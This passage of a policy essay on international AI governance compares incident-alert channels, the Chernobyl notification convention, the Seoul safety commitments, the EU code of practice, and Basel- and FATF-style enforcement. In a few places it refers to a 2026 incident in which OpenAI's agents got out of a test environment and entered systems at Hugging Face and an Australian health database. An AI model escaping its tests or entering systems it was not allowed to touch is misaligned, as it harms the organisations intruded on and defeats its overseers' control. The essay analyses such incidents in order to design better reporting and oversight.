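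Competition law also limits what members can tell one another. Companies may generally exchange technical safety information, but they risk an antitrust case if they exchange commercial plans or agree to hold back products. The two can be hard to separate. For example, if a developer warns its rivals about a dangerous ability in its next model and says it will delay the release by two months to fix it, the warning is useful but also reveals its launch schedule. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was restricting exchanges even on distillation. A 2015 US law exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing indicators of cyber threats, but a finding that a model can help with biological weapons would hardly count as one. Governments could help a good deal by stating clearly which safety warnings are lawful.

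The Forum's six members in 2025 did not include xAI, Mistral, Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. If OpenAI had told the Forum in June that its agents could get out of a test, Google and Anthropic could have checked their own test environments, which might have prevented a similar incident elsewhere. But unless a member had passed the warning on, it would not have reached either of the two organisations whose systems OpenAI's models entered.

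### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed on their own channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Their previous official dialogue on AI was in May 2024, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the growing number of incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials then discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American side used those consultations to propose alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

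The leaders' agreement was less specific. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in three sentences. The two sides would hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, though the Chinese ministry kept "AI". The difference may be only a preference in wording, but it leaves some doubt about whether the channel covers every AI system or just the most advanced ones.

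Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Chinese negotiators seem to have known what was missing, since the plans reported for the November talks covered nearly all the choices above. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the talks as saying that the two sides would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would also discuss which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what to do if a side failed to report. The account warned that the mechanism must not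 remain a verbal promise. The American plans were compatible with this. On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The November meeting produced much less. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes only one sentence to it, reporting that Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).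 If both governments understand this agreement the same way, it goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Neither article mentions the incident channel.

It is also doubtful whether the promised exchange between officials took place. The governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange by the day before the Shenzhen summit began, and on 24 November a caption to Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin still described it as due that month. The public record up to then shows no agreed trigger, deadline or staff. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

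Staffing may decide whether the channel lasts. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of that channel after the change of US government mainly to its staffing. The new channel depends heavily on Bessent, whose department deals mostly with trade and finance. Career officials on both sides, with a duty desk and regular drills, would give it a better chance of surviving the next election. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues similarly that the two governments need a habit of talking. Even a good channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American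 counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

This channel would have done little for the victims in June and July. The American government could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it, and it would have had no obvious reason to tell Beijing about an intrusion into an American company or an Australian database. The channel is better suited to a case that has not happened yet, in which American AI agents get into a Chinese power company and Beijing has to decide whether it is under attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. An expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina worries that malfunctions could be misread in the same way. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow measures such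 as incident communication and joint exercises.

An alert helps in such a case only if the other side believes it. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident once the victim complained. A warning is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own attack, or if it includes records the victim can compare with its own. The channel should therefore set a short deadline and require some technical detail, though both governments will be reluctant to meet either requirement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a planned agreement on crisis communication between the two militaries. That agreement could help if the system involved is a weapon, but someone will have to decide which line to use.

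### The alert system promised in Paris

The Paris Call, which Government.nl published as the Paris Declaration, has a wider scope than the agreement between the US and China. Its signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They would share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase is broad enough to include a dangerous test result. Reports could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

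They also recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Nuclear officials have had a seven-level scale for events since 1990, so a government told of a "level 5" event knows roughly how serious it is. Mengesha points out that AI incidents are harder to classify because one failure can spread from computer security to biology, and some harms build up gradually.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the declaration, so a working alert system would have connected the developer with the victim in July. Australia did not sign, so its government would have depended on another member to pass on the news. This assumes that the signatories go on to build the system.

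| | Frontier Model Forum | US-China channel | Paris alert system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI | "Incidents", undefined | Serious cyber and control incidents and early signs of serious harm; classification not yet agreed |
| **Recipients** | Member companies | The other government | Signatory companies and governments |
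| **Deadline** | None published | "Swiftly", according to Bessent | "Timely" |
| **Detail** | Not published; competition law sets limits | Not settled | Not settled |
| **Protection for the sender** | Confidential exchange between members | Not settled | Confidential channels for whistleblowers; nothing specific for companies |
| **Receiver's duty** | None published | Not settled | None |
| **Likely effect in June and July 2026** | Other developers check their test environments | Almost none | OpenAI warns Hugging Face; Australia hears only indirectly |

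### What states agreed after Chernobyl

Governments have previously written a treaty for sharing warnings about accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident almost three days later, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September that year, and it entered into force on 27 October.

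Besides political pressure and a modest text, the negotiators had the IAEA's 1985 voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, so much of the thinking was already done. It also helped that only three states had to accept the convention before it could enter into force, and that others could apply it provisionally in the meantime.

The convention covers most of the design questions. It applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that may affect the safety of people in another state. The state concerned must notify the IAEA and any states that may be affected "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must add details as they become available, such as the probable cause, the weather and the measurements so far, and may mark some as confidential. The IAEA passes the notice on to other members. Each party names a contact point, and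 the IAEA keeps its own open at all hours. The duty covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

The convention has no penalty for failing to give notice. States have observed it reasonably well but not perfectly, though serious accidents have been rare enough that the record is short. Japan was in contact with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, but South Korea complained three weeks later that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. A worse case occurred in Europe in 2017, when monitoring stations in many countries detected a cloud of ruthenium-106. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was responsible, and no government gave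 notice of an accident. The levels in Europe were low, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply even if the material was its own.

A government that hides a nuclear accident knows that it will probably be found out. Radioactive particles cross borders, instruments detect tiny amounts of them, and the mix of isotopes and the wind can show where they came from. In the calculation above, q is close to 1 for a large release, so even a weak duty to report works fairly well.

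For AI, q is often much lower. An agent's traffic can look like any other intruder's and may come from rented computers in a third country. The victim can see what happened on its own systems, but the developer holds the records that show which model was responsible and what it was trying to do. Hugging Face could count the agents' actions but would have needed OpenAI's records to understand why the agents took them. When a company discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, there is no trace of it outside the company.

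An AI version of the convention would therefore need a substitute for the Swedish instruments. A legal duty to keep complete logs would help, particularly if developers had to share them with victims, as Clément Delangue proposed to the Security Council. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, because they may be the only people able to report a hidden capability. The inspectors that a treaty on limits would require could also check for unreported incidents, but states would find inspectors much harder to accept than a duty to report incidents.

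A treaty would also add a step. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents put the duty to notify on states, which owned or closely supervised their reactors. For frontier AI, a company would have to tell its government, which would then have to tell the victim's government, and either could delay the message. In a club that includes companies, they can send warnings directly, as the Paris signatories could if they built their system. But a treaty backed by national law could bind a company such as Google or Meta that chose not to join the club.

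### Small groups and the people they leave out

The main reason to keep such groups small is to reduce the risk of leaks. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a warning, ten recipients together have about a 10% chance, and 193 have about an 86% chance. A leak can do damage when the warning describes a weakness that nobody has fixed. Members of a small group also deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that leaks warnings or never shares its own can expect to receive fewer in future.

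This is plausible, and I think it is right for technical details. But there is little public evidence that members of small groups share their own failures, partly because the secrecy that encourages candour also prevents outsiders from checking. Membership also depends more on wealth and technical ability than on exposure to harm. Australia develops none of the leading models, yet one of them entered its health statistics service. A hospital system in a poorer country might be just as exposed and have fewer people to notice an intrusion. Withholding warnings from it would protect the developer's secrets but put patients at risk.

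The nuclear convention suggests a way to separate the two problems. Its parties must notify all states that an accident may affect, not just members of a trusted circle, and the first notice contains too little detail to help an attacker much. Members of an AI club could likewise keep technical details among themselves until someone had fixed the weakness, but promise to tell any organisation whose systems a model had entered, whether or not it was a member, within a day or two of finding out. The Paris signatories could adopt this rule without a treaty, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are already among them. Under this rule, Australia could have learned of the intrusion into its database without joining any club, provided that OpenAI had noticed it.

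## Setting standards and getting companies to follow them

A rule that developers must warn any organisation whose systems their models have entered could be written in a paragraph, but getting companies to follow it is harder. Somebody has to write the rule, companies have to adopt it or a state has to make it law, and somebody has to check whether companies comply. Voluntary rules for frontier AI have mostly been written and adopted quite easily, but usually nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

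### The Seoul company commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and by February 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed twenty. The signatories include most of the leading American developers, Mistral, Samsung and three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

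*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would assess the risks of a model throughout its life, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also publish a safety framework setting out these thresholds and procedures before the next summit in February 2025.

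This is a stronger promise than anything in the Paris Call, whose signatories did not agree on any limits. But each company sets its own limits and can revise them, even after reaching them.

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six did not, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

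Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* shows, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the summit. That leaves nine new frameworks from the seventeen signatories that had none. This is a respectable result for a voluntary text, and the deadline, which the Paris Call lacks, probably helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, and several companies published theirs within days of the February summit.

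### What the companies promised in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each point would score 54%, three times the median, without waiting for new research. This is a good argument for a common standard.

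Companies scored lowest on the most basic part, defining how much risk they would accept, where none reached even 25%. Several also measured their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would allow them all to lower their standards together. Mengesha suggests that companies dislike fixed triggers because a precise trigger restricts managers and weakens their bargaining position with regulators. If the trigger causes too many false alarms, the company also comes under pressure to relax it.

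### Failing to act and failing to disclose

Stelling and colleagues rated the text of the promises, not whether companies kept them. The best study of whether companies kept their promises covers an earlier set of eight, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

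The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, but companies that join such a forum might have scored higher anyway.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be correct, because none of the other five companies scored above two thirds, which limits the average to at most 21%.

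A company got a point only if its public documents showed that it had taken the measure, so the scores do not prove that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have some reason to keep their security measures secret. A few of the signatories also hardly develop models.

If companies have taken a share *a* of the promised measures and publicly documented a share *r* of those, their score is *a* × *r*. A score of 17% could mean that companies took every measure and documented about a sixth of them, or that they took a third and documented half. The score is therefore a minimum for the share of measures companies have taken, and a fair measure of what the public can check.

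Scores can also overstate companies' performance. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

Asking companies directly is one way to tell whether they have failed to act or have just not disclosed what they do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sent a survey to the nine companies in its July 2026 index, and five answered. The institute cites OpenAI's answers as showing that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. In this case the policy was missing, not just undisclosed, although California law already required OpenAI to report some incidents to the state.

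Seven experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These grades depend partly on the experts' views. Each could choose how to weight the evidence, and one indicator was endorsement of a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The index is more persuasive on specific changes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason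 to follow.

Some companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. This is reasonable in the race described earlier, because a developer that stops alone gets the worst payoff. But a conditional pledge is useful only if someone can check what the competitors are doing. Otherwise each company can decide for itself that the others are racing, and use that to justify continuing.

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

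Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by September 2026, five of them that year. Revisions can be useful, since a company that never updated its tests would soon be testing for the wrong things, but outsiders need to know what changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of its changes. Those eight pairs contained 392 substantive changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader could not have learned from the company's account that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention that type of commitment at all.

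Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. In a later version it dropped the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to about 48% if 173 new commitments are included as improvements, so it is not clear that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. More worryingly, companies failed to identify 70% of the weaker commitments but only 52% of the stronger ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did much of the coding and nobody else independently checked Zhu's decisions.

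A company could easily remedy this by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change to the text. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions but not for the largest, in which Zhu found 86 substantive changes.

| Study | What it scored | Evidence | Result | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | 16 companies on the White House promises | Companies' public documents | Average 53% | The company did not act or did not publish |
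| **Stelling and colleagues** | 12 safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks | Median 18% | The company promised little, whatever it does |
| **Future of Life Institute** | 9 companies on safety practices | Public material and a survey | C+ to F | The company did not act, publish or answer, or the experts disagreed with it |
| **Zhu** | Changes between versions of frameworks | The texts and the companies' accounts of them | 64% of changes not fully identified | The company did not explain what it changed |

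### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reports

The G7 tried to solve the disclosure problem directly. Its 2023 Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary reporting system with 39 questions about how organisations follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

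By November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese and seven American. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the results. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a South Korean preparatory school. The reports varied in length, from 10 pages for Anthropic to 60 for Microsoft. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers had not reported by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the system submitted a report.

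Most of the reports were general and hard to verify, so they would have been little help to a customer comparing two developers. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so it could answer without explaining how. Most organisations did not separate current practices from plans, and they seldom gave figures such as error rates. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models.

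The reports may have been more useful to the organisations that wrote them than to outsiders. In the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, several participants said that the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. These improvements help the organisations, but they do not give outsiders a way to check whether an organisation has kept its promises.

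In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a shorter version for small and medium-sized firms and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to use it. This should produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones from frontier developers. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what the audit found. A few reports with this information would be more useful for frontier safety than many new ones from firms that only use AI.

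### Formal standards bodies

Formal standards take longer to write, but companies and regulators in many countries already know how to use them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Company employees, academics and officials draft its standards in working groups. National standards bodies then vote on them, with one vote per participating country.

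A draft passes the main ballot if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A single government therefore cannot block a standard the way it could in a club that works by consensus. China and the United States both take part, so this is one of the few places where they already negotiate AI rules together.

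ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in almost six years. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, avoids going out of date by describing how to manage risk rather than how much risk is acceptable. An organisation can pay an accredited certifier to confirm that it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its controls. But a certified company may still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The Network's guidance on testing is closer to what a frontier standard would need, though it covers only automated tests.

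In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Larger countries have more weight in its final votes. The European Commission also has considerable influence, because a company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it.

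In 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations to deliver standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Those standards cover high-risk uses such as recruitment software, not frontier models. The Future of Life Institute expects standards for general-purpose models in August 2027 or later.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

When the EU passed the AI Act in June 2024, it left the details of developers' duties to a code of practice instead of waiting for these standards. Independent experts wrote the code in less than ten months, with comments from companies, academics, governments and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

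The safety chapter of the code applies to the most capable models. A signatory must maintain a safety framework, much like the ones promised at Seoul, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must review the framework at least once a year and send the office any update, with an explanation, within five business days. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity.

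Companies can refuse to sign the code, but the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show it another way. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba took no public position.

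Whether a company signed the EU's code of practice is a poor guide to what it does. Meta refused to sign but, by Zhu's count, added 57 commitments to its own safety framework in 2026. Mistral signed but has no public framework. It may have given one to the AI Office in confidence, or its models may fall below the level at which the safety chapter applies. The AI Office can find out which is the case, but this is not clear from public information.

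Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other authority has comparable powers written specifically for frontier models, though it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them.

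California took a more limited approach. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The rule could also encourage vague promises, since a company that promises to run a particular test before every release can be fined for missing one, while promising to test "as appropriate" is much safer.

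Neither California's law nor the EU code has solved the problem of unexplained revisions to companies' frameworks. California requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general summary. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60% of changes before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards. There were too few revisions to attribute the increase to the law, but there was no sign of improvement. It would be easy to add a duty to publish a redline showing each change to the text.

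California's law took effect 19 months after the Seoul summit, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect after 26 months. The Council of Europe convention will take much longer to enter into force. Legislators might well have acted without Seoul, and the AI Act was almost finished by then. But the frameworks gave legislators a kind of document that companies already knew how to write, and the laws made those documents harder to ignore.

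### The Basel Committee's method

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has used national law in a similar way in many countries at once. Central bank governors from the main rich countries founded it in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. The committee has no founding treaty, and its decisions have no legal force.

Supervisors from the member countries first agree on a rule by consensus. Each then puts it into national law or regulation. Since 2012, reviewers from other members have compared the national rules with the agreed text and published a grade, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

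The Basel Committee's first major rule, in 1988, required international banks to have capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A country that demanded more capital than others put its own banks at a disadvantage, so each had a reason to be lenient. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, which other countries knew their banks might have to meet in New York and London. Within a year, the whole committee had a draft.

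The published grades have had a weaker effect. In 2014 the committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but the EU kept some of the exceptions reviewers had criticised. Unlike the Financial Action Task Force, the committee has no blacklist. The United States had not fully implemented the committee's 2017 reforms by the end of 2025.

The table compares who can stop a rule under each arrangement and who checks it.

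| | Seoul commitments | ISO/IEC standard | EU code | Basel rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | The host governments or the companies | More than a quarter of the votes cast | The Commission | Any member |
| **Adoption** | Each company | Each company, unless a law or customer requires the standard | Each company can refuse the code, but not the Act | Each country's legislature or regulators |
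| **Checking** | Nobody has this job | A certifier, if the company hires one | The AI Office | Supervisors check banks; reviewers from other members grade national rules |

### Would the Basel method work for AI?

The method depends on supervisors with powers in their own jurisdictions. The EU now has such a supervisor for frontier AI, and China can require developers to register public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. The United States, where the leading developers are, has no federal equivalent. An executive order in January 2025 revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements, and federal testing of frontier models is voluntary.

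The US government can still intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. These were significant interventions, but a supervisor would inspect every developer regularly, hold them all to published rules and be able to explain its decisions to supervisors abroad.

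California and New York have frontier AI laws and could fill part of the gap. New York put its new oversight office in the department that supervises banks. But a state cannot commit the rest of the country, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A Basel-style committee that relied on these two states would have an uncertain future.

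The second condition is that companies need access to foreign markets. Frontier developers sell worldwide, and few would willingly give up customers in the EU. This gives Europe some leverage, but less than New York and London had over banks. European businesses want the best models, so excluding one would hurt them as well as its developer. Restricting market access has even less effect on a model that a company uses only internally, and it is difficult to keep out a model that anyone can download.

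Bank supervisors also agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8%. They argued about how to adjust assets for risk, but they could check the ratio against a bank's accounts. Frontier AI has no such measure. The Network's institutes could not get matching scores even on a reading test, and none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had properly defined an acceptable level of risk.

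A committee of AI regulators could therefore begin with rules that do not need an agreed measure of danger, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. New York requires a report within 72 hours, California allows 15 days, and the EU code sets 2 to 15 days depending on severity. Regulators could agree on one timetable, put it into their own rules and publish reviews of whether they had done so. They could do the same for redlines and auditor independence.

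### A new standards forum, and who would write the rules

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made a broader proposal at the UN Security Council, where they called for common testing standards. OpenAI had already called for global institutions that could slow development when needed, according to the Future of Life Institute. As reported, neither executive's proposal specifies who would vote on the standards or who would enforce them.

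The American government opposed a global regulator at the same meeting. But its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. This approach is compatible with the early stages of the Basel method, in which every country keeps control of its own law. Such cooperation would achieve little, however, unless the United States also gave one of its institutions the power to apply the results.

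Developers could write their own rules in a forum they promote. They have done so in their frameworks, and they weakened some of the most important commitments when competition increased. Large companies could also support rules that they can afford but smaller competitors cannot. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

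The Basel Committee made a similar mistake in 2004, when it allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Banks produced very different figures for similar assets, and in 2017 the committee limited how much a bank could lower its requirement by using its own model. AI developers that choose their own danger thresholds have at least as much freedom as those banks did.

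Companies should have some role in setting standards because they know the most about how their models fail and which tests are practical. The EU gave them a more limited role when it asked independent experts to write its code and let developers comment on the drafts. A new forum could go further by publishing those comments, allowing only public authorities to vote, and requiring companies to show every later change to their frameworks in a redline. Developers would still influence the rules, but the public could see what they asked for and who agreed to it.

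## Enforcing limits and checking compliance

A redline can show that a company has weakened its safety rules, but it imposes no penalty. Limits on dangerous development need stronger enforcement because a state or developer may gain a great deal by breaking them. Somebody has to notice the breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a limit, inspectors catch it with probability q, and it then pays a penalty P. Breaking the limit is worth G − qP on average, so the developer does better to comply when

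q × P > G.

If a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking a limit and the penalty is $10 billion, the chance of detection must be above 20% to deter it. With a $4 billion penalty, the chance must be above 50%, and with a penalty below $2 billion, even perfect inspectors would not deter the developer.

Existing laws do rather badly on this test. The EU caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain in the example. California's $1 million cap would hardly matter. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market is a more serious threat than either fine. Detection must also come early, as in the repeated game, because the penalty may otherwise arrive after the cheat has secured its lead.

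Suppose the penalty also costs the states that impose it $3 billion, perhaps in lost exports. Making the threat is free, but carrying it out after the damage is done means losing $3 billion for no immediate return. A developer that foresees this will discount the threat. If it sees only a 50% chance that the states will impose the penalty, the chance of detection must be above 40% to deter it (0.4 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $2 billion). If it sees less than a 20% chance that they will impose the penalty, even certain detection will not deter it.

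The states may punish anyway to discourage later breaches. This is harder when many of them share the benefit. Suppose punishing one cheat costs $3 billion and is worth $500 million to each of ten states. It is worth $5 billion to the group, but no state would pay for it alone. They can agree in advance to split the cost, or look for a cheaper penalty.

Penalties also deter less if they sometimes fall on states that comply. If a compliant state has a chance r of losing the same $10 billion, the condition becomes (q − r) × P > G. When r is 10%, the chance of detection must be above 30%.

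### How the Financial Action Task Force gets results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a penalty that is easy to impose. The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. Its forty recommendations describe the laws and supervision a country should have, including a requirement that banks identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most of them through regional bodies.

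Officials from other countries then read each country's laws, visit its regulators and give it two sets of grades, one for what the laws contain and one for how well they work. The country can dispute the report but cannot block it alone, and the FATF publishes the result. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and monitors an agreed plan of reforms. A much shorter black list, which has included North Korea and Iran for years, comes with a call for countermeasures.

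The FATF cannot fine anyone. Most of the penalty for being on its grey list comes from private banks, which can themselves be penalized for weak controls on money laundering. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures in its own. When a country joins the grey list, banks may ask its customers for more documents, charge them more or stop serving them. The FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but the EU usually adds them to its own high-risk list, and European banks must then make such checks. A large bank loses little by giving up a small country's business, so the threat of losing banking services is credible.

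The best-known estimate of the effect comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), who studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The weak government that puts a country on the list may also deter investors, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used a machine-learning method to select which of many economic and political factors to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, or about $1.5 billion for a country with a GDP of $20 billion.

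Other studies found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general fall in bank flows to listed countries. These studies measured different things over different periods, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. But the 7.6% estimate is probably at the high end, since no set of controls captures everything that worries investors.

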